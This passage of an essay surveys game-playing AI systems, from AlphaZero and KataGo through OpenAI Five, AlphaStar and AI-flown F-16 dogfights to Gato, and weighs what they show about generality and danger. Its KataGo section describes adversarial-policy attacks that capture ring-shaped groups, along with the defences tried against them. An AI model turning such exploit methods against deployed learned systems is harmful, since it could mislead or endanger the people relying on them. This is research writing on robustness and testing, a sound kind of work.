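| Playouts | Yes | No | No |
| Use of the board's symmetry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact rules for simulating moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clear result for every game | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, left the technique out of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go. They also stopped tuning the search to each game, except for scaling the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. Programmers still had to design a way to encode each game's positions and moves for the network.

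AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each of chess, shogi and Go. In chess it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi it won 90 against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8. In Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was much better at choosing which positions to look at. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but that training used more than 5,000 specialised chips.

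DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. As Plaat notes, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. The Atari result had the same limitation.

The unchanging rows of the table also limit how much the result shows about the open world, where a search has no rules that give the exact outcome of every action. DeepMind later reduced the need for exact rules with MuZero, which learned its own model of a game and used it to search, but MuZero still needed a score and a great deal of practice.

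### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that a single AI system might improve so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components, spread across many companies, to prevent this. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's view. One laboratory had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and built a stronger program with a simple design. Go programs had gone from no threat to professionals to far beyond them in about two years, without needing to improve their own design. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he thought these results were not what one would expect if AI progress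 had to be slow and specific to each domain.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Systems that do many kinds of work combine many tools, he argued, and most of the difficulty lies in managing the combination. Finding another good tool is therefore little evidence of whether a few simple tools will ever be enough for a task as broad as running an economy.

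DeepMind's own ratings allow a partial check of Yudkowsky's claim about human knowledge. An intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, had the new network design and training method but still started from human games and used hand-designed features. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. So about 1,100 points of the improvement came while the human knowledge was still there, and only about 330 came when it was removed. The versions may have differed in other ways, such as training time. But Yudkowsky's view that architecture matters a great deal gets clearer support from these figures than does the idea that human knowledge was holding the program back.

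The comparison between three days and several centuries also leaves out how much more practice AlphaGo Zero needed than any person. It played 4.9 million games in those three days. Somebody who played ten games of Go every day for 50 years would finish about 180,000, so AlphaGo Zero's total amounts to roughly 27 such lifetimes.

AlphaZero arrived less than two months after Yudkowsky's essay and strengthened his case. It used a general method to overtake programs like Stockfish, whose chess knowledge programmers had spent decades refining. Later language models were a bigger problem for Hanson's position, since a single network could do many tasks that would once have required separate programs. But those models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they don't support the idea that AI can do without accumulated human knowledge. Companies also connect them to search engines, code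 interpreters and other tools, much as Hanson would expect.

None of this settles whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists "big, lumpy innovations" that greatly improve a system's performance among the things that could change Hanson's mind. AlphaGo Zero was arguably such an innovation within Go, but Hanson was asking about the whole economy.

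The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Zero learned "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats what a mind can do as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaGo Zero had tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and its symmetries, and convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detectors all over the board. By this standard DQN, the Atari program, was closer to a blank slate because it had neither rules nor search.

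DeepMind had listed most of these items itself, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. DeepMind meant that nobody had taught the program how to play Go well, and Marcus meant that its designers had chosen machinery that suits board games, both of which are true. Search, which is part of that machinery, added more than 2,000 Elo points to the program's playing strength. The symmetries seem less important, because AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero without using them.

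Marcus also suspected that DeepMind had tried its Atari program on Go and not reported the failure, but his only stated reason was that trying it would have been easy. A stronger point is that a person who knows Go can say whether a position is symmetrical, or lose territory on purpose, while AlphaGo Zero could do neither. This is another example of Brooks's gap between performance and competence, which soon appeared in Go play as well.

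### The ring of stones that KataGo overlooked

AlphaGo's single loss to Lee Sedol had already suggested that its strength was uneven. After the second game of that match, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in the essay *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that superhuman play might look evenly matched to people until the machine wins. He later added a note that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the essay.

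Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched systematically for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained an adversarial policy, a way of playing learned by looking for one particular opponent's weaknesses. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal connections. They began training against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started winning.

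The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but only through a scoring technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary still had stones inside KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, it got no points for territory that still contained those stones. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

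They then trained a second adversary, this time against the corrected program, and found a more serious weakness. It also worked on the original KataGo:

| Simulations per move by KataGo | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

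The adversary wins by leading KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Although KataGo beats professionals, amateurs easily beat the adversary by playing ordinary Go.

People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. On a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that had no connection to the team. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several Go programs with the same method.

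The human wins show that the attack can work without special access to KataGo's network or the large amount of computing used to develop it (about 14% of what KataGo's own training had used). The problem also extends beyond KataGo. Wang and colleagues cite a separate team that trained an attacker to win 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move.

KataGo can beat any human who plays normally, but its skill failed in a kind of position that self-play had presumably seldom produced. The second step, from a skill to altered conditions, therefore fails here even for a far superhuman player. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences.

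This weakness is not a reason to worry less about very capable systems. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. They found it by having a program play against a fixed copy of KataGo that could not retaliate. People facing a dangerous system might not have that opportunity.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring was already forming. The original adversary then won almost no games, but after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

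Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two other defences on later versions of KataGo. The May 2024 version had trained on such positions for much longer, but a new adversary still won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary used a different trick to win 91% of games against a December 2023 version running 512 simulations per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from capturing back.

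For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. The final KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had practised against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations. Even at 65,536 simulations, the last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% of games.

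These attacks mostly used rings of slightly different shapes or with different stones inside. A person who has learned to protect one ring has little trouble with the others, but KataGo's training did not carry over from one to the next. The defences did lower the attackers' success rates at high levels of search, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make attacks too demanding to carry out.

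The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches and learns how they relate. Tseng and colleagues suspected that convolution might make rings hard to recognise because its detectors look at small areas. The new program also lost to ring attacks, so convolution is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers think the cause may be self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never discover an error that both sides share, but their experiments do not test this directly.

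Marcus had written that he would be astonished if a Go program worked as well, with similar training time, without convolution "or something doing similar work". The transformer in this experiment reached professional level, so strong play does not require convolution itself. But a transformer also processes every patch in the same way, which may count as similar work, and professional level is well below KataGo's best.

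### From Go to formal proof

In *AlphaGo Zero*, published when DeepMind announced the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with other "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Proving theorems is also a highly structured problem. In the formal language Lean, a mathematician writes each step of a proof so precisely that a program can check it. The statement still to be proved is like a position in Go, each proof step is like a move, and completing a proof that Lean accepts is like winning.

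Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains how the company's AlphaProof system uses the AlphaZero loop in this setting. One language model translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. A second proposed proof steps, and a search tried combinations of them to prove or disprove each statement. Training on each proof that Lean accepted made the second model more likely to propose the steps in it, which helped with harder problems.

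In 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs took up to three days on some problems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand.

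The results are easy to trust because Lean checks every step. A weakness like the Go programs' blind spot for ring-shaped groups could make AlphaProof miss a proof, but Lean would still reject a wrong one. It is less clear what the results show about the trained network, because AlphaProof kept learning during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it had a full solution. Some of its skill may therefore have come from practicing on these similar problems.

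*Nature* published the method in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers acknowledged that it has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how AI systems have since moved on to open research problems, though not all of them use this loop.

AlphaProof is good evidence that the method works outside games. It does not show that a trained system can transfer, because AlphaProof started from a language model and not from a network that had learned Go or chess. It also relied on human knowledge, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random connections. AlphaProof's language model was trained on human text, and the system practised on problems adapted from human mathematics. A Go program can start from random moves because even a badly played game has a winner. Random proof steps would almost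 never produce a complete proof, so AlphaProof would almost never have been rewarded, which was the problem DQN had in Montezuma's Revenge.

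## Combat games: Dota 2, StarCraft II and simulated dogfights

On 11 August 2017 a program built by OpenAI beat Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, at the video game Dota 2 in front of an arena crowd in Seattle. Elon Musk had helped found and fund OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit research company. That evening he posted a picture on Twitter with the words "In the end the machines will win" and wrote that everyone should be concerned about AI safety because AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". North Korea had just threatened a missile strike on Guam, as Segarra reported in *Elon Musk* (2017).

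Musk had already called AI an existential risk a month before the match, but he posted the warning on the same evening that he praised the program for winning at something "vastly more complex" than chess or Go, according to GeekWire (2017). Reza Zadeh, a machine-learning researcher, replied that AI on its own would not endanger people for the foreseeable future, but "AI combined with weapons, maybe". Three years later a program beat a fighter pilot in a simulator, and by 2023 programs of this kind were flying a real jet against a piloted one.

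### One hero against one hero

In the usual form of Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings.

OpenAI's program played one against one, and both sides used the same hero, Shadow Fiend. *PC Gamer*, in *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI*, said these conditions heavily favored the program. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) replied in effect that some tournaments include one-against-one matches and that the company had added no simplifications. Both accounts are accurate, because the rules were standard for one-against-one matches, which are a much smaller game than full Dota 2. Musk's comparison with chess and Go fits the full game better than the one-against-one version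 Ishutin lost.

The Dota 2 program learned by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, but without a tree search. It received numerical data about the heroes, creeps and terrain instead of a picture of the screen, and earned rewards for winning and for intermediate successes such as killing creeps. Its developers chose a few dozen sets of items that it could buy and trained one opening manoeuvre separately. It reacted in 67 milliseconds, while people typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see.

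OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat Arteezy, whom OpenAI called the top overall player, by 10 games to 0. But a few days before the Ishutin match, a professional called Pajkatt won a game against an earlier version by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early, which that version had never faced in self-play. OpenAI then added the wand to the list of items used in training.

OpenAI also let people at the tournament try to beat the program however they liked, and they played more than 1,000 games. One successful trick was to lure the program's creeps into a chase around the map until dozens had joined in, while the program's undefended tower slowly fell. Another was to buy two cheap items that gave a speed advantage and an early kill. Several strong players simply outfought the program in the opening. The organisers had offered 50 prizes for beating it, and htxt reports that players had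 claimed them all by the end of the night.

So the program played one match-up well, but it failed when opponents changed their behaviour in some quite simple ways. The day after the match, Irpan (2017) had suggested a useful rule in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*: if something isn't mentioned or shown in a demonstration, assume that nobody has proved it works yet. He guessed that the program could play only Shadow Fiend against Shadow Fiend, but he didn't mean this as a criticism, since it makes sense to try the easier problem first.

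### "This is the triggering event"

In *Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI described the win as a step towards systems that achieve "well-defined goals in messy, complicated situations involving real humans". Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told reporters the win was a step towards more general systems that could learn important real-world tasks, "like being a surgeon".

The company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever made a fuller argument in a June 2017 email to Musk, which described self-play as "a key path to AGI". He wrote that an opponent of equal ability always provides the right level of challenge, as children do for one another, so the only way to keep winning is to become more intelligent "without bound". By this reasoning, a game with simple rules could produce very complex behavior.

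This argument has two problems. First, copies of a program can share a blind spot, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones later showed. Second, the contest rewards winning at that game, so a program can get much better at Dota without learning anything about surgery. Sutskever seems to have known the limits of OpenAI's program. A month later he wrote that it could still "be exploited by playing weirdly" and listed ideas that researchers still lacked, including how to use an understanding of one thing to learn another.

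On the night of the match, Musk wrote privately to OpenAI's leaders, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." OpenAI (2024) published the emails during a legal dispute with Musk, so the selection favors its side. By its account, OpenAI had learned from its Dota work in early 2017 that it would need far more computing power than it had imagined, and it spent the weeks after the match negotiating a for-profit company to pay for it. If that is right, the demonstration affected the future of AI by helping persuade people to spend much more on the next program, an effect that had little to do with what this one could do.

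### Five copies of one network

OpenAI Five, the successor, played the five-against-five game. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and it made a decision every fourth frame, which comes to about 20,000 per match. For each decision, it received roughly 16,000 numbers as input and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single network with 159 million parameters that controlled the whole team, with five copies running at once, one for each hero. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the program's behavior. The latest version played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest.

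OpenAI had to decide how far each hero should pursue its own rewards. It used a number it called team spirit, τ, which rose from 0 to 1 during training:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

Suppose one hero earns 10 points for a kill and its four teammates earn nothing, so the team's average is 2. If τ is 0, the hero keeps all 10 points. If τ is 0.5, it gets 6 and each teammate gets 1. If τ is 1, all five get 2, and a hero can then gain by sacrificing itself whenever this helps the team enough.

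OpenAI let some people play on mixed teams with the network. The commentator Sheever said that a computer-controlled teammate had died trying to help her and that it "believed in me". The formula explains the sacrifice without assuming that the teammate believed anything about her. The mixed teams are still evidence of some flexibility, because the network had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, and OpenAI had expected that it would need special training to cooperate with people.

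Training also dealt with long-term planning, which Russell had thought would require abstract actions. OpenAI had expected to need something similar, but OpenAI (2018) reported that an existing method could learn over long periods if it ran at a large enough scale. The discount factor rose to 0.9997 per decision, so a reward about five minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one. With the Atari program's settings, a reward lost half its value when it was less than five seconds away.

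The intermediate rewards made this easier because the program received feedback during the game instead of only at the end, after 45 minutes. In an experiment with the one-against-one game, OpenAI rewarded only winning and losing. Training was about ten times slower, and the program reached semi-professional level instead of beating the best players. Scale therefore achieved much of what Russell had expected from abstract actions, with help from people who knew which smaller successes lead to a win.

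### Seventeen heroes out of 117

OpenAI Five lost to professionals at the 2018 world championship. In April 2019, after eight times as much training, it beat the reigning champions, OG, two games to none. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself, according to OpenAI (2019).

The match still used a restricted version of the game. Teams could choose from 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows 6,188 possible teams of five instead of about 168 million. The rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written code decided the order in which heroes bought items. OpenAI had tried training with 25 heroes, but the system's play with the added ones had reached only about the 95th percentile of players before the match. OpenAI also dropped one hero, Lich, after an update significantly changed his abilities. A professional would also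 have had to relearn Lich, but would not have needed months of play.

Berner and colleagues accepted that beating one team does not show a broad understanding of the game, so for four days they let anyone play against the program online. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. OpenAI counted 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, including some abandoned before the fighting had started. Without those games, the program won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42, so some teams won more than once, which hints that they had found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

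This is much better evidence of robust skill than the 2017 match. The public had four days to find tricks and mostly failed. But the test used the same 17 heroes and the same version of the game, so it measured how well the program coped with unfamiliar opponents and gave little evidence of how it would cope with unfamiliar rules.

### The same code in a robot hand

In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, his speech before the OG match, Brockman called the learning code general purpose because it "doesn't know it's meant for Dota". His evidence was a robot hand called Dactyl, which learned to turn a block so that a chosen face pointed up. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) says that Dactyl used the same algorithm and training code as the Dota program, but with different settings, a different simulated environment and a separate network of a different design.

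Dactyl was trained only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 100 years. Nobody could simulate friction and rubber fingertips accurately, so the training program varied these properties randomly between runs. A network that works in many slightly inaccurate simulations is more likely to work in the real world. On the physical robot, Dactyl managed a median of 13 successful turns before it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached the maximum of 50. Without the random variation, the median was zero. OpenAI had used the same method in Dota, varying properties such as the heroes' health and speed after an early program struggled against human opponents.

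A year later the hand could manipulate a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) again credits the reinforcement learning code from OpenAI Five, along with a new way of varying the simulation. The hand solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest scrambles. The networks learned to manipulate the cube, while an existing algorithm worked out which faces to turn.

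These results support the claim that a training method can carry over from games to the open world, but they leave open whether it can produce a single system that does many tasks. Packt Hub (2019) quoted a post that compared OpenAI Five to an insect, with instincts that handle surprises in its own environment but no ability to pick up new skills quickly. That comparison fits the evidence fairly well. Berner and colleagues' conclusion was also narrower than Brockman's speech. They expected the method to work for any two-team contest that a computer could simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel, which does not include surgery.

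### AlphaStar and the speed of a mouse

DeepMind chose StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each player picks one of three races, which have different units. At any moment a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions, and much of what the opponent is doing is hidden.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program, played under conditions that changed considerably in less than a year:

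| | December 2018 | January 2019 | Online games, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map at once | Movable camera | Movable camera |
| Races played | One | One | All three |
| Result | 10–0 against two professionals | Lost one live game | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

One of the two professionals, TLO, was not playing his usual race. The other, MaNa, was among the strongest players in the world with his usual race, and he won the live game in January.

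DeepMind announced the first results in *AlphaStar* (2019) and attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, while its human opponent MaNa averaged 390. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what those actions were. MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game, when he was switching between his workers and a building, which achieves almost nothing, whereas AlphaStar's came in battle, when it was giving precise orders to many units. In 14 five-second stretches of combat against MaNa, AlphaStar exceeded a rate of 400 actions a minute. Korzekwa found no case where a human professional clearly did the same without padding the count with repeated or unrelated commands. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but stressed that this was hard to prove.

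DeepMind limited the later version to 22 actions in any five seconds, a cap that TLO helped to choose. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that halving the limit hardly changed AlphaStar's strength against other programs. Removing it made AlphaStar slightly weaker, perhaps because it then practised fast fighting instead of varied strategies. These findings make speed a much less likely explanation for the later results, though they do not show why MaNa lost in 2018.

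Human examples mattered more in StarCraft II than in Go. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but StarCraft has too many possible plans for random play to find the good ones. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded games, and at that stage it was already better than 84% of players. In a smaller experiment, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for a version that used no human data. A program that never acts gets 0 on this scale.

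Self-play in StarCraft also tends to cycle through strategies. A program may learn a second strategy that beats its first, then a third that beats the second but loses to the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs, some of them only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Adding these "exploiters" raised the main programs' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Wang and colleagues later attacked KataGo in much the same way, except that KataGo could not learn from its defeats.

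The league did not remove every weakness. MaNa had won his live game by exploiting an obvious failure in how AlphaStar managed its units, although that version had trained for only seven days. He said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses" in the final version. In its final online test, AlphaStar played the full game under anonymous accounts and won 61 of 90 games. Its opponents had no chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure whether people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. OpenAI Five was tested that way, but with a restricted set of heroes.

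In its October post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind called the results strong evidence that general-purpose learning techniques can work in "complex, dynamic environments involving multiple actors". The claim is reasonable for the techniques, but the trained programs were much less general, since DeepMind used a separate network for each of StarCraft II's three races.

### From a simulator to a real F-16

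In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight contest. Eight teams had spent less than a year teaching programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a dogfight, which is combat close enough for the pilots to see each other. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then won 5–0 against a human pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset. The pilot, call sign "Banger", had recently completed the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

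The simulation gave the software exact information about the position and movement of both aircraft, which no pilot has in real combat. Aviation Today (2020) reported that a weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the event called the software's aiming "superhuman" but said the contest was very different from real F-16 training. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) also quotes the DARPA program's manager on the "limited environment". DARPA said its goal was to earn pilots' trust. The agency planned for software to handle the dogfighting while the pilot on board made the larger decisions and supervised several aircraft.

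In December 2022, AI programs controlled a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, on 12 test flights, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Their opponents and weapons were still simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. DARPA (2023) reported that the test team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulations.

In 2023 the X-62A, under AI control, flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres before letting the two jets fly at each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software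 over 21 flights. The safety pilots could switch the AI off independently, but never had to do so during the dogfights.

Before these tests, the Air Force had kept machine learning out of systems that control flight because of the risk. The military already used automation for more predictable jobs, such as the system that stops an F-35 from hitting the ground. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) describes that system as following known rules. A learned program has no comparable list of rules to check. With a gradual build-up, an off switch and people on board, testers could try the program without having to trust it first.

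Kaye reports in *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* that the Air Force would not say who won. The flights are good evidence that a learned program can control a fighter safely under supervision, but without a known result they are weak evidence about how well it fights. Bill Gray, the test school's chief pilot, said that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that testing could begin, not the goal, and that the lessons would apply to any autonomous system. Like Brockman's claim about Dota, Gray's claim is about what people can reuse, since the program in the X-62A did not become able to do other jobs.

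### Danger without generality

A program that can only dogfight could kill someone if it controlled an armed aircraft. Like the drones that worried Lanier, it could be dangerous without learning to do other tasks. The X-62A is a documented case of such a program already making much of the move from simulation to real flight, with people still able to switch it off.

The Dota program controlled nothing outside a video game, and an opponent who got a magic wand early in the game could confuse it. Musk's warning of a risk greater than a nuclear-armed state therefore has to rely on what the method might produce later, with more computing power and ideas nobody had yet found. That argument could still be right, but it was Sutskever's argument about self-play and scale, and Ishutin's defeat added only a little to it.

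The two dangers also call for different precautions. Regulating weapons, as Zadeh advised, would address most of the harm a dogfighting program can do, because that harm depends on how many aircraft people build, arm and launch. Such regulation would not cover a system that could find its own ways to cause harm, for example by persuading people or breaking into computers. Musk's worry was closer to this kind of system, which would have to be far more general than either game program.

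If a game program fails when its opponent does something unfamiliar, that weakens the claim that the program is a step towards a machine nobody could stop. But the same kind of failure in an armed aircraft could lead it to attack the wrong target.

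## One network trained on many games, and whether the skill carries over

DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game and each race in StarCraft II. In May 2022 it presented Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned photographs, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Gato directly tests the third step in the argument from a score to a danger, the step from a general method to one system that does many tasks.

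A network can learn many tasks without any of them helping it learn the others. A network that learned 50 games this way would be more like 50 separate programs. If learning the 50 games makes a 51st easier to learn, which researchers call transfer, then success on the 50 is evidence about how the network would do on games nobody has tried it on yet.

### Screens, words and button presses in one sequence

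Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, explain how they turned everything else into tokens too:

- Each piece of a word becomes one of 32,000 numbers.
- Each picture becomes a row of patches, 16 by 16 pixels each, in reading order.
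- Each button press becomes a whole number below 1,024.
- Each continuous measurement, such as the angle of a robot's joint, is squeezed into the range from −1 to 1 and rounded to one of 1,024 levels.

A stretch of Atari play is then a sequence made up of the patches of one screen, a separator, the button press, the patches of the next screen, and so on. To play, Gato predicts the next button press, the game carries it out, and the new screen joins the sequence.

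Training reduces this sum over the sequence:

−Σ m × log p(token | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability Gato gave to the token that came next, and m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for pictures and sensor readings, which Gato doesn't have to predict. If the recorded player pressed "left" and Gato had given that a probability of 0.5, the press adds −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

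Gato learned by imitation, not from reward. In its simulated tasks, it mostly imitated recordings of other programs trained by reinforcement learning. DeepMind therefore needed these specialist programs before it could train Gato.

Reed and colleagues scored each task from 0% for random play to 100% for the expert program. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. That count makes its range look wider than it was, because 254 of the tasks came from a single set of 3D environments. On Atari it matched or beat the average human on 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games did so on 44. Sharing one network among so many tasks therefore seems to have made Gato somewhat less skilled. The team had kept Gato to about 1.2 billion connections so that it could control the robot arm in real time, and expected a larger version to do better.

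### Four tasks that Gato had not practised

Reed and colleagues measured transfer by removing four tasks from the training data. They then gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each task and compared it with networks that had less prior training data or none.

| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Training on everything helped most; text and pictures alone did not help |
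| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Training on everything helped most; text and pictures alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Training on similar 3D tasks was enough; text and pictures also helped |
| Atari Boxing | No earlier training helped |

In Boxing, a network that started from random connections seemed to do better than all the other networks. The team suspected that the game looked too different from the rest of the training data. But that data included dozens of other Atari games, and even training on those didn't help Gato learn Boxing.

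Gato did much better on the robot arm. Its robot training had only shown a red block being placed on a blue one, and the new task was to put the blue block on a green one. After training on some simulated demonstrations and 500 on the real arm, which took under three hours to record, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts.

In both tests, the team had to adjust Gato's connections to teach it the new task. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Gato's input held only 1,024 tokens, which sometimes covered just a few moments of play, and in early tests on new environments, adding a demonstration to its input made little difference.

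Reed and colleagues also warned that a behavior such as arcade-game fighting might carry over to the wrong setting. The Boxing result suggests that this was unlikely for Gato itself.

### "The Game is Over!"

Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the project at DeepMind, drew a larger conclusion on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In Marcus's summary, de Freitas thought AI needed more data, more efficiency and bigger servers, but no new paradigm. In a second tweet, which The Next Web reproduced, de Freitas wrote that solving these scaling challenges "is what will deliver AGI".

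Marcus called this hypothesis "scaling-über-alles". According to an article at downes.ca, he also complained of a "triumphalist culture" in AI. The article described two of de Freitas's colleagues on the project, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, as more cautious. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought some "fundamental concepts" were still missing. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* considered the experiment separately from the slogan. It judged that Gato had succeeded in the team's test of whether one agent could do many tasks and then learn more with little extra data, and asked how far that success could be generalised.

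Reed and colleagues trained Gato in three sizes, and with the same amount of data the larger ones scored higher on the tasks they were trained on. Larger versions also needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new block shapes. But the team ran the four-task transfer test with only one size of network, so the results don't show whether earlier training would have helped a larger Gato learn Boxing. De Freitas may have been right, but his claim went well beyond what the experiment measured.

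### Games that the agent has never met

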